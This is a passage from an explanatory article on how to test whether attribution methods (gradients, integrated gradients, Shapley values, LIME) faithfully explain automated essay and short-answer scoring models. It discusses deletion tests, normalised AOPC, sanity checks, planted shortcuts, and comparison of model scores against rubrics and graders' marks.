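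None did so consistently. The plain gradient was the most biased towards particular positions in five of six comparisons. On the strings of full stops and commas, its position bias, measured from 0 (an even spread) to 1, reached 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for integrated gradients. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient was most biased towards the start of the text. Bias towards particular symbols varied less between methods and depended more on the model. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 cases, but BERT had less symbol bias in 15 of 18, so the newer model did not consistently give less biased explanations.

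In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues joined three real sentences that each stated a cause, or three that stated none, and presented them in all six orders. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. When explaining BERT, the methods still highlighted the last sentence slightly more, especially in texts without causes. In those texts they also highlighted more punctuation and function words, apparently because there was nothing better to highlight. The same may happen with an essay that lost marks for what it left out.

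In essay scoring, a method's bias toward the beginning or end of the text would be easy to mistake for insight, because introductions and conclusions do matter to graders. Kamp and colleagues tested only small classifiers, but there are hints of similar biases in generative models. Liu and colleagues found raised scores for the earliest tokens in one of their examples and attribute them to attention sinks, a known tendency of language models to direct attention to the first tokens regardless of their content. A group that trains its own scoring model can repeat the first experiment by training a copy on essays with shuffled grades. Shuffled grades contain no information about the essays, so any pattern in where the highlights fall must come from the method or from the model's architecture and earlier training.

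Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. An outlier is therefore suspect, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods can share a bias. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same number, use the same units and baseline, and have had enough runs for their results to stabilize before concluding that they disagree.

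### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey ends with a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes or relies on attributions. The right-hand column below shows how someone might fill it in for an essay scorer.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Version of the model, scoring prompt, training data; expected score from 1 to 6 |
| 2. Units and display | Sentences; signed scores; the same colour scale for every essay |
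| 3. Baseline | The essay with sentences deleted and the gaps closed |
| 4. Meaning of absence | The model reads only the remaining sentences; each stays with probability one half |
| 5. Path or sampling | 250 random combinations per essay |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Weights of a fitted line; they need not add up to the exact difference from an empty page |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Random seeds; spread of each sentence's score over five repetitions |
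| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the highlights change when the model's weights, or its training labels, are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Error in predicting new deletions; change in the highlights after a harmless edit |
| 10. Known failures | Broken references after deletion; effects of sentences that work only together |

The survey treats large language models as an open problem, and the checklist omits some details needed for reporting on them. The report should include the date of the runs as well as the model version, because a commercial model can change without notice. It should also include the sampling settings, the number of times the program scored each text, and whether it kept the model's written reasoning fixed or let the model reason again.

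## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

If a heat map ranks one sentence of an essay far above the others, removing that sentence should change the score more than removing another. Several tests check predictions like this. It makes sense to start with those that need only the model's outputs, which are easier to run, before those that need the model's weights or a retrained copy.

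### Deletion and keep-only tests

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked sentences one by one, without putting any back, and has the model score what remains after each step. A keep-only test removes everything except the highest-ranked sentences. If the ranking is faithful, the score should move quickly in the deletion test and stay close to the original in the keep-only test. Researchers call these results comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively.

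The invented essay from the previous section shows why a ranking needs both tests. It has a claim A, evidence B and filler C, and scores 3.8. Suppose one method ranks the sentences A, B, C and a worse one ranks them A, C, B. The deletion test gives both rankings the same result. Deleting the claim lowers the score to 1.4, and then deleting either the evidence or the filler lowers it to 1.2, because the evidence adds little without the claim. The keep-only test distinguishes the rankings, because the claim and evidence score 3.6, while the claim and filler score only 2.2.

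Both tests need a random baseline, because deleting sentences also shortens the essay. If the model rewards length, a method that ranks long sentences highly may look better than it is, because deleting them removes more text. Evaluators can correct for this by deleting random sentences of the same lengths, over several random draws, and reporting how much more the score changes when the ranked sentences are deleted.

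Sentences that raised the grade should be tested separately from sentences that lowered it. Otherwise their effects cancel out, and a ranking that correctly found both kinds looks useless.

If deleting a highly ranked sentence doesn't change an essay's score, the attribution may be wrong, or the essay may make the same point elsewhere. Deleting every sentence that makes the point can show which is true. The model may also not need the essay's text at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites models that still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one, and treats this as evidence against any explanation that attributed the prediction to those words. A useful check for an essay scorer is to give it only the essay question and see what grade it assigns.

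A method that computes attribution scores by deleting one sentence at a time has an unfair advantage when the test does the same. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the standard criticisms. Such a test is itself an attribution method, so it may only measure how similar two methods are. A fairer test uses changes the method has not tried, such as deleting random groups of sentences, and compares the model's actual scores with those the method predicts.

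### The area over the perturbation curve

Researchers usually condense a deletion test into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is the average drop in the output over all the steps:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without the i highest-ranked pieces) ]

For the invented essay, the ranking A, B, C gives drops of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, so its AOPC is 2.6. Deleting from the bottom of the ranking instead measures sufficiency, for which lower is better. Sufficiency is 1.6 for the ranking A, B, C and 2.07 for A, C, B. Some papers, including the one by Walker and Ewetz, measure the output that remains after each deletion rather than the drop, so a low number in those papers means a faithful ranking.

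AOPC works for comparing attribution methods on one model, but it misleads when the models differ. Edin and colleagues show this with two models that each output a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. With all four inputs present, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Yet these correct attributions get an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second model relies mostly on one input and its output falls sooner as inputs are removed.

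Interactions between inputs matter even more. In another pair of toy models, the first needs two inputs together, as a grade might need both a claim and evidence, while the second needs only either one, as when an essay repeats itself. AOPC scores can range from 0.65 to 0.925 for the first model and from 0.325 to 0.6 for the second, so the worst ranking of inputs for the first scores higher than the best ranking for the second.

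Edin and colleagues found similar gaps between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the best achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models. Their remedy, normalised AOPC, places each score between the lowest and highest that any ranking could reach on that model and text:

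NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the invented essay, the lower and upper limits of AOPC are 1.6 and 2.6. A ranking that puts the evidence first, then the claim, then the filler has an AOPC of 2.33, or 0.73 when rescaled so that the limits are 0 and 1.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is infeasible for 25 sentences. Edin and colleagues instead use a search that keeps only the B most promising orders at each step, which takes about B × N² model runs for N sentences. B = 5 was enough on most of their datasets and would mean about 3,100 runs for a 25-sentence essay, but one set of news articles needed B = 1,000.

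Normalising hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model, but it often changed the ranking of models. On longer Yelp reviews, the sufficiency rankings before and after normalising had a correlation of 0.97 for methods but only 0.47 for models. An exam board choosing a method for its existing scorer can therefore skip the extra computation, but a board choosing the scorer with the more faithful explanations needs it, even if the candidates differ only in their random seeds.

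### The problem of unnatural text

A score can also change because the shortened text is unnatural, even if the deleted words mattered little. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that unnatural inputs can make a language model refuse to answer, and that even a missing comma can change its output. They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models.

There are several replies, but none is complete. Edin and colleagues note that the test is about the model, so text that looks like nonsense to people spoils it only if the text is also strange to the model. The random baseline helps because random deletions damage the text too, but the damage may not be equal. Removing the sentence that introduces an argument leaves more broken references than removing an example.

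The size of the deleted piece also matters. An essay with one sentence missing still resembles real student essays, many of which are short or disjointed, and clinical notes are often fragmentary already. Deleting every fourth word makes an essay much less like the training data, so the objection applies more strongly to token-level tests.

Another way to address this problem is to replace text instead of deleting it, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs do so for this reason. Replacement has its own problems, but if a ranking passes the test with both deletion and replacement, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

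Soft perturbation goes further and makes the removal random. In the keep-only version, the program keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks out the rest. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are identical, but the program keeps 2.4 words on average for the first method and 0.6 for the second, so the first looks more faithful. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score s to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same average share π of the m tokens:

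(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

The test is then repeated for different values of π. With Llama and Mistral models, no attribution method was consistently best on the corrected keep-only test. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the test still blanks out whole tokens, so its inputs are still not natural text.

### Stability under paraphrase and retraining

The next test is to make harmless edits to the essay, such as rewording a sentence or correcting the spacing, and then score it and explain the score again. Since language models can give different answers to identical inputs, the tester should first run the unedited essay several times to see how much the highlights vary without any edits.

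If an edit changes both the score and the highlights, the instability is in the model, and a faithful attribution *should* change. If the highlights move but the score stays the same, either the method is noisy or the model reached the same score in a different way. More runs and a deletion test on both versions can help distinguish these cases. Stability alone proves little, since a program that always highlighted the first sentence would be perfectly stable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) treat robustness as secondary, something to improve once a method is known to be correct.

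Retraining the model from different random starting weights is a harder test. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that attributions for classifiers differing only in these weights ranked words differently, even when the classifiers' predictions matched. Attributions to sentences may be somewhat steadier. In *More Than Words* (2021), two BERT models trained on film reviews had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases, but tokens were steadier than sentences on a dataset from Wikipedia.

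Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a model for each task, changing only the random seed. They kept the copies that were equally accurate and compared their explanations only for texts on which all of them agreed. When the models had to distinguish sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the explanations were almost identical. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one copy's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. Explanations may vary in the same way when an essay loses marks for lacking a thesis.

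Attributions from two copies of a model can highlight different words and both be faithful, because the copies may rely on different words. But this limits what an exam board can tell a student. If two equally accurate copies of a scorer give an essay a 4 for different reasons, the highlights from one copy explain only that copy's output, and the board can't present them as the definitive reasons for the grade. The board could show only the highlights that recur across several copies, or use a simpler model. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), a logistic regression on linguistic features did not have this problem, but it was less accurate.

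### Randomised models

An attribution should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, in all layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and then recomputing the attribution. If the attribution barely changes, it can't be describing what the trained model does. For example, the gradient attribution for the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the attribution.

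Sarpong and Commey recount that two image methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. They call the check necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative. Failure is not always conclusive either. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a method can fail because of the choice of task or because processing discards the signs of the scores.

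*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* also counts it as a failure that attributions for an untrained model were more faithful than random ones. This seems too strict, because an untrained network still computes some function of the text, and a good method should describe that function better than chance. The useful comparison is between the attributions for the trained and untrained models, which should differ.

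Randomizing a model's weights and checking whether the attributions change is most useful for testing methods that read the model's internals. A method that only deletes text and records the output will nearly always pass, since a model with random weights gives different outputs.

### A planted shortcut

None of the tests so far compares an attribution with a known right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create one by training a model to rely on particular tokens and checking whether each method finds them. An exam board could adapt the procedure like this:

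1. Choose a rule, for example that one invented word means a high grade and another a low grade.
2. Insert the words into copies of some training essays, and change the grades to follow the rule.
3. Train one model on the original essays and another on the mixture. Both should do about equally well on ordinary essays.
4. Test both on new essays that contain the invented words. The model trained on the mixture should follow the rule almost perfectly, and the other should do no better than chance.
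5. Compute the attributions for the model that learned the rule, and count how often the invented words come out on top.

Step 4 is essential because it shows that the model uses the planted words. In the experiments, models trained on the mixture got at least 99.7% of the test texts right, while the others got 50%.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets: a single token, a token that counts only when another is present, and a pair whose order decides the label. The table shows the lowest and highest precision over these nine combinations. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were part of the shortcut. An LSTM is an older type of neural network.

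| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.38 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, masked baseline | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

No method was best on both networks. For BERT, the plain gradient did very well if the program scored each token by the length of its gradient vector and badly if it used the vector's mean. This is compatible with the finding by Kamp and colleagues that the plain gradient was usually the method most biased towards certain positions. Their models had no signal to detect in random text, whereas the models in this test had learned a very strong one. A biased method can still detect a strong signal but mislead when the signal is weak, which is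 a worry for essays.

A method that found easy shortcuts could still miss harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found a single-token shortcut, but in long film reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when the token's effect depended on another token. A board should therefore plant a shortcut as complicated as the influence it is worried about. With a closed model, it could add the rule to the scoring prompt instead of retraining, and check in the same way that the grades follow it.

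A planted answer also avoids a limitation of deletion tests that Haufe and colleagues emphasise. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but blood pressure also rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Removing age makes the model worse, so a deletion test correctly confirms that age is important to the model, but a doctor may wrongly conclude that age is a sign of the disease.

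### Questions that attributions cannot answer

A student who sees that length contributed +3 to a grade may want to know whether writing more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can't reliably answer such questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values, have both properties.

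Suppose two models score essays purely by length, and both give an empty page a 1 and a 500-word essay a 4. In the first model, the score peaks at 400 words and then declines, while in the second it keeps rising beyond 500. Completeness forces the attribution to length to be +3 in both models, so the attribution doesn't show whether adding 50 words to the 500-word essay would lower the score, as in the first model, or raise it, as in the second.

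The theorem generalises this example under three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the actual input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.
- The user knows nothing else about the data or the training that would narrow down the possible models.

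Take any two ways in which the model might respond to small changes in the feature, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the model does and doesn't have the behaviour in question. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both. If a rule always has at least an 80% chance of detecting models that respond to a change, there are models that don't respond for which it gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

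Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. In one simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution didn't match the curve's local direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

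They did not test text, and the theorem fits some text methods better than others. Integrated gradients work on continuous numbers, as the proof assumes, but a sentence is either present or absent and can't be changed by a small amount. Shapley values for sentences can still mislead about the effect of deleting a sentence. Suppose an empty page scores 1, either of two similar sentences alone raises the score to 3, and both together score only 2.5 because the model penalises repetition. Each sentence has a Shapley value of +0.75, although deleting either one would raise the score by 0.5. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can avoid this.

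Complete attributions still divide the total difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the tokens, and if the model is linear, they also correctly predict the effect of changing the input. Gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes. For any other specific change, the user can edit the text and run the model on it, which gives the exact output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs a broader question takes. Suppose the output can't change more than L times as fast as a feature, and the user wants to know whether shifting the feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Trying n random shifts never gives a false alarm, and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

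1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features that may act together, it takes about 20,000 runs. Language models are not guaranteed to be smooth in this way, since a comma can change the output, so tests on text cover only the edits that someone has tried. This is often enough. For example, testing whether cutting the second paragraph would change a student's grade takes one edited essay, scored enough times to average out the randomness.

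### A worked example with classroom transcripts

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) applied deletion tests to a task much like essay scoring. Their data were transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, divided into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to students. The researchers used 4,775 segments for training and the other 1,230 for testing.

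The researchers compared two kinds of scorer. Eight were older language models such as BERT, fine-tuned on the training segments. These encoded each sentence separately and converted a weighted average of the encodings into a score. The researchers then computed a Shapley value for every sentence. The other nine were large language models that saw a few examples and gave a whole-number rating. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each of these models to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. They then deleted the top ten sentences one at a time and scored the segment again after each deletion.

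The table shows the total change in score after ten deletions for the six models studied most closely. A positive number means the score fell. The random figures are ten times the reported average per deletion. "Borrowed" rankings come from three models of the other kind.

| Scorer | Own ranking | Random sentences | Borrowed rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 for all three |
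| ALBERT base | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.28 to 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.57, 0.10, 0.13 |
| Mistral Small | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.16, 0.03, 0.05 |

For BERT large, each deletion of a Shapley-ranked sentence lowered the score by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.008 for random sentences of similar length. The total drop over ten deletions was 0.33, which is small on a seven-point scale but substantial relative to the 0.41 standard deviation of BERT large's scores. The score is also a weighted average over a segment that can have more than 200 sentences, so ten deletions can change it only a little. The first deletion lowered the score most and later ones had less effect, as expected if the ranking is good. BERT large encodes each sentence separately, so the objection that deletions create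 unnatural text hardly applies.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that Shapley rankings are more faithful than the large models' own lists, partly because deleting the sentences on those lists barely affected the fine-tuned models. But Qwen's list was not meant to explain BERT large, so this result doesn't show that the list is unfaithful to Qwen. The two kinds of ranking had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.085, or one or two shared sentences out of ten, but faithful explanations of different models might also differ.

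The results for Qwen look like better evidence. Deletions based on its own ranking changed its score by 0.39, and more than a third of that change came with the tenth deletion, supposedly the least important. Deletions based on the smaller models' rankings changed it by about 1.3 to 1.4. If these results are sound, the other models' Shapley values identified what affected Qwen's score better than its own Shapley values did.

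Something other than the choice of sentences, such as a difference in how the program prepared the shortened transcripts, could have caused this shift. Much of it came with the first deletion, and it is surprising that one sentence from a 15-minute lesson should matter so much. The borrowed rankings lowered Qwen's average rating from 2.80 to about 1.4 or 1.5, close to the minimum of 1. The random baseline can't rule out another cause, because the researchers reported it only alongside each model's own ranking.

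The results for the other two large models have no clear pattern. Llama's score fell less with two of the borrowed rankings than with its own, and rose by 0.57 with the third. For Mistral Small, one borrowed ranking raised the score by 0.16, and the other two had about the same small effect as its own.

The design also put the large models at a disadvantage. The prompt for the lists attributed the score to an expert, although a model had predicted it, so the large models were explaining somebody else's judgement. The prompt also called for influential sentences without separating those that raised the score from those that lowered it, and opposite effects cancel out in the reported averages.

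The evidence supports only the conclusion that Shapley values found sentences that influenced the fine-tuned models they were computed from. Testing whether they also explain a large language model better than its own list does would require computing them on that model and testing both rankings with the same random baseline.

Even the most accurate fine-tuned model, DeBERTa V3 large, was off by 0.96 points on average, the same error as giving every segment the same middling score. BERT large, which had the clearest Shapley results, was off by 0.97. Some of this error may not be due to the models, since each segment had only one expert rating, and raters normally also consider tone of voice and what they can see in the classroom. But a school that showed teachers BERT large's highlights would be faithfully explaining a score that was no more accurate than a constant guess.

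## Checking essay-score attributions against the rubric

Deletion tests can show that a sentence raised an essay's score, but not whether it should have. That depends on what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers in educational measurement call the construct. For an essay exam, the construct might be skill in argument, and the rubric is the exam board's attempt to define it.

### Why agreement with graders is not enough

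Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter "Validity" is a standard text in the field, described two ways a score can go wrong. It can reflect something outside the construct (the quality it is meant to measure), as when neat layout raises a grade for argument. This is construct-irrelevant influence. It can also miss part of the construct, which Messick called construct under-representation. A scorer that responded only to vocabulary and grammar would have this second problem, because they are only part of good writing.

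Michael Kane's later work treats validation as an argument made up of several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is from the essay to its score. Others are from the score to how the student would do on similar tasks, to the student's skill outside the exam, and to a decision such as a pass.

For automated scoring, a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer covers agreement with human graders, the distribution of scores, reliability and differences between groups of students. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, uses its measures for a scorer of persuasive essays. The main one is quadratic weighted kappa:

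κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got grade i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two graders' grades were statistically independent. A disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The resulting score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Human graders of these essays reached 0.745. To check for bias against a group, such as English learners, Ormerod takes the difference between the group's average machine score and average human score and divides it by the typical spread of the scores.

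A scorer can do well on such measures for bad reasons. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human grades and word count on ASAP 2.0, a public set of 24,728 essays by American students. A program that only counted words would have the same correlation with the graders, even though it would not assess the essays' arguments.

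Going from "the scores match" to "the features behind the scores are relevant to good writing" requires evidence about what produces the score. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) follows earlier work in calling this step the explanation inference. Attributions can help detect two problems. If a faithful attribution assigns a lot of influence to text that no criterion covers, something irrelevant to the construct may be affecting the score. If a criterion has hardly any influence across hundreds of essays, the scorer may under-represent the construct. A single essay isn't enough to show the second problem, because the student may have written nothing relevant to that criterion.

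Putting the rubric in the prompt doesn't supply this evidence. Kucia and colleagues compared prompts that only named what to grade with prompts that included the full rubric. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised agreement with human graders from 0.533 to 0.601 on ASAP 2.0, where each essay gets one overall grade. On ELLIPSE, where essays by English learners each get six separate grades, it lowered agreement from 0.321 to 0.235.

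With the shorter prompt, the same model graded grammar on ELLIPSE 1.04 points lower on average than people did, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating such gaps on a small sample and adjusting for them. Adding a constant makes the average match the human average, but it doesn't change how much each sentence influences the score.

### Criteria without a location

Some criteria apply to particular places in a text. A spelling mistake is in one word, and a piece of evidence is in one or two sentences. In the essays Ormerod studied, annotators marked leads, positions, claims, counterclaims, rebuttals, evidence and concluding statements, about 11 passages per essay. A heat map can show how features like these influence the score.

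Coherence depends on how sentences relate to each other, so swapping the second and third paragraphs of an essay may ruin the argument without changing a word. An attribution method that only deletes sentences can't detect whether such a swap would change the score. Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, avoided this problem by explaining scores with linguistic measures instead of highlights. They started from 1,592 measures of qualities such as cohesion and variety of vocabulary, and some of these measures span several sentences. However, their feedback didn't point to specific places in the essay, and they left it to others to combine the measures with highlights.

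A missing argument has no tokens in the essay for an attribution to highlight. Whether the omission should affect the score depends on the rubric and the student's age. Ormerod notes that American state standards introduce counter-arguments at about grade eight, so a scorer that penalised sixth-graders for omitting them would be applying the wrong standard.

For criteria of this kind, an exam board can test the scorer with edits designed for the criterion:

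| Criterion | Where the evidence is | Edit to try |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | At each error | Correct the errors and change nothing else |
| Use of evidence | In identifiable sentences | Replace the evidence with an irrelevant fact of the same length |
| Coherence | Between neighbouring sentences | Reorder sentences within a paragraph |
| Organisation | In the order of the whole essay | Reorder the paragraphs |
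| Considering objections | Nowhere, if the student left them out | Add an objection and a reply |

The last edit needs a control. If adding an objection raises the score, the cause may be the extra length, or that the added passage is better written than the rest of the essay. The board should also add a passage of equal length and quality but with no objection to the original essay, and compare the two scores.

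### Two sets of scores with the same leading features

Hemenway and Wolfe compared what drives a scoring model with the criteria in its rubric. They used responses from students in grades 6 and 8 to three writing prompts, with about 12,700 responses per prompt. Human graders had given each response one score for Expression (analysis, development, organisation and style) and another for Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). The researchers trained a separate DeBERTa model for each prompt and each kind of score. The six models agreed well with the graders, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.89.

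The researchers explained these scores using 61 features of each response, such as average sentence length, the variety of words and the number of punctuation problems, rather than attributing them to tokens or sentences. They fitted simpler surrogate models to predict DeBERTa's scores from these features. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It reproduced 81% to 95% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores on responses that were not used to fit it. Three alternatives that first combined the features into a few groups or factors reproduced 26% to 86%, even though the researchers tested them on the same responses they had used for fitting.

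Hemenway and Wolfe computed Shapley values only after that, to find which features mattered most to the forest. This order makes sense because a surrogate that leaves half of the variance unexplained is a poor guide to the scorer, even if it is easy to read.

Expression and Conventions depended on much the same features. They shared 17 of their 20 most important features for the first prompt, 15 for the second and 18 for the third. Measures of vocabulary and analytical language mattered more for Expression, while clause length, readability and control of sentence structure mattered more for Conventions.

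To compare these results with the rubric, one of the researchers listed in advance which features belonged to which criterion. The rubric correspondence is then

A = Σ_{j∈M} Iⱼ / Σ_{j∈T} Iⱼ

where T is the set of the 15 most important features, M is the subset that appears on the list, and Iⱼ is the average size of feature j's Shapley value, ignoring its sign. The result was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

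Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible explanations for the low figure, and their data can't tell them apart:

- The DeBERTa models may really grade Conventions partly by general qualities such as cohesion and completeness, which tend to go with correct grammar.
- The 61 features may measure grammar too crudely. The grammar count, for instance, checked only certain patterns of agreement between subject and verb.
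- The researcher's list may leave out legitimate connections between features and criteria.

The high figure for Expression is just as uncertain. The most important feature in all six surrogates was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. It counted as matching the rubric for Expression, under organisation, but broad features like it counted against the match for Conventions. Much of the gap between 90% and 12% probably arises because the list of matching features for Expression included the same leading features that the list for Conventions left out.

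Cohesion strength would also appear important if the scorer simply rewarded longer responses, and the formula would count this as a match with the rubric. "Response completeness", another leading feature, depends only on length, rising with each sentence up to five and then staying the same. The study reports no surrogate based on length alone, which would show how much of the 81% to 95% the other features add. It also doesn't report the correspondence for randomly ranked features, which would be high if most of the 61 features were on the Expression list. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that they designed several of the features with the rubric in mind and that nobody else checked the list.

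Experiments on the DeBERTa models could distinguish between the explanations. If correcting every error in a response clearly raised its Conventions score, the scorer would be responding to errors that the features missed. If adding sentences raised the score, the scorer would be rewarding development or length. The added sentences would need the same error rate as the rest, because a lower rate would make the response more correct on average and deserve some credit. To check the list, other people would have to draw up their own.

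This study explains scores through features, so its results can help a board review its scorer. A student might learn from them that cohesion generally matters, for example, but not which paragraph lacks it or whether cohesion raised or lowered the grade.

### Comparing highlights with graders' own

An older approach is to have graders mark the words that mattered to them and measure how much those words overlap with the model's highlights. Researchers have tried this on short answers, where the evidence is usually in a particular part of the text.

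Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, asked 20 people with teaching experience to grade 60 answers and mark the words that raised or lowered each answer's quality. For each answer, the researchers measured the overlap between the words marked by the grader and those picked out by BERT's attention, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.252, compared with 0.149 for randomly chosen words.

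The overlap was almost as high, at 0.248, when only one of the two had given the right score. People and models can evidently pick out some of the same words and draw different conclusions from them, so overlap is weak evidence that a score is right. The graders' marks were also incomplete. They covered strengths in 74.5% of answers but weaknesses in only 42.5%, so they are a poor guide to what should lower a grade.

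In a follow-up, five graders saw BERT's highlights and five did not. Those who saw them agreed slightly better with the official scores (a kappa of 0.74 against 0.71) but took about 12 seconds longer per answer. With groups this small, the difference in agreement could easily be chance.

*ExASAG* (Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues, 2023) used longer answers from a university course in data mining. In 200 answers, two annotators marked the passages that justified a verdict of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The researchers counted a match when the words shared by the annotator's passage and the model's made up more than half of all the words in either. Integrated gradients matched in 45% of answers and SHAP in 46%, which corresponds to F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.63 (F1 combines precision and recall). In a trial on 20 answers, the two annotators scored 0.81 against each other.

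These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because the program always picked as many sentences as the annotator had. With a new answer, it would also need a way to set how much to highlight. The comparison also lacked a random baseline. The annotators' passages averaged about 50 words in answers not much longer than 150, so even random sentences would sometimes have matched.

Neither study tested whether the highlighted words influenced the model. Sato, Funayama and colleagues (2022) measured both this influence and the words' overlap with graders' evidence in *根拠箇所に基づく自動採点結果の説明*, a Japanese paper on explaining automated scores. They used answers to exam questions that award points for specific pieces of information, with the graders' evidence marked for each of 33 scoring criteria. They trained models in several ways, some with an extra penalty when the model's attention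 or integrated gradients differed from the graders' marks.

The table gives the overlap and deletion rate for each method. Overlap is the F1 score against the graders' marks, so higher is better. The deletion rate is the share of words the program had to mask, starting with the highest-ranked, before the predicted score changed, so lower is better.

| Training | Attention: overlap | Attention: deletion rate | Integrated gradients: overlap | Integrated gradients: deletion rate |
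|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.477 | 0.226 | 0.462 | 0.196 |
| Attention also fitted to graders' marks | 0.793 | 0.230 | 0.558 | 0.170 |
| Integrated gradients also fitted to graders' marks | 0.549 | 0.158 | 0.753 | 0.144 |

Training attention to match the graders' marks made its highlights much more like human ones, but no better at identifying the words that changed the score. In one example, attention highlighted nearly the same phrase as the grader, but the program had to mask 47% of the words before the prediction changed. Integrated gradients highlighted words around the phrase, and the prediction changed after the program masked only 12%. The model seems to have relied on these neighbouring words, even though its attention highlighted the phrase the grader marked.

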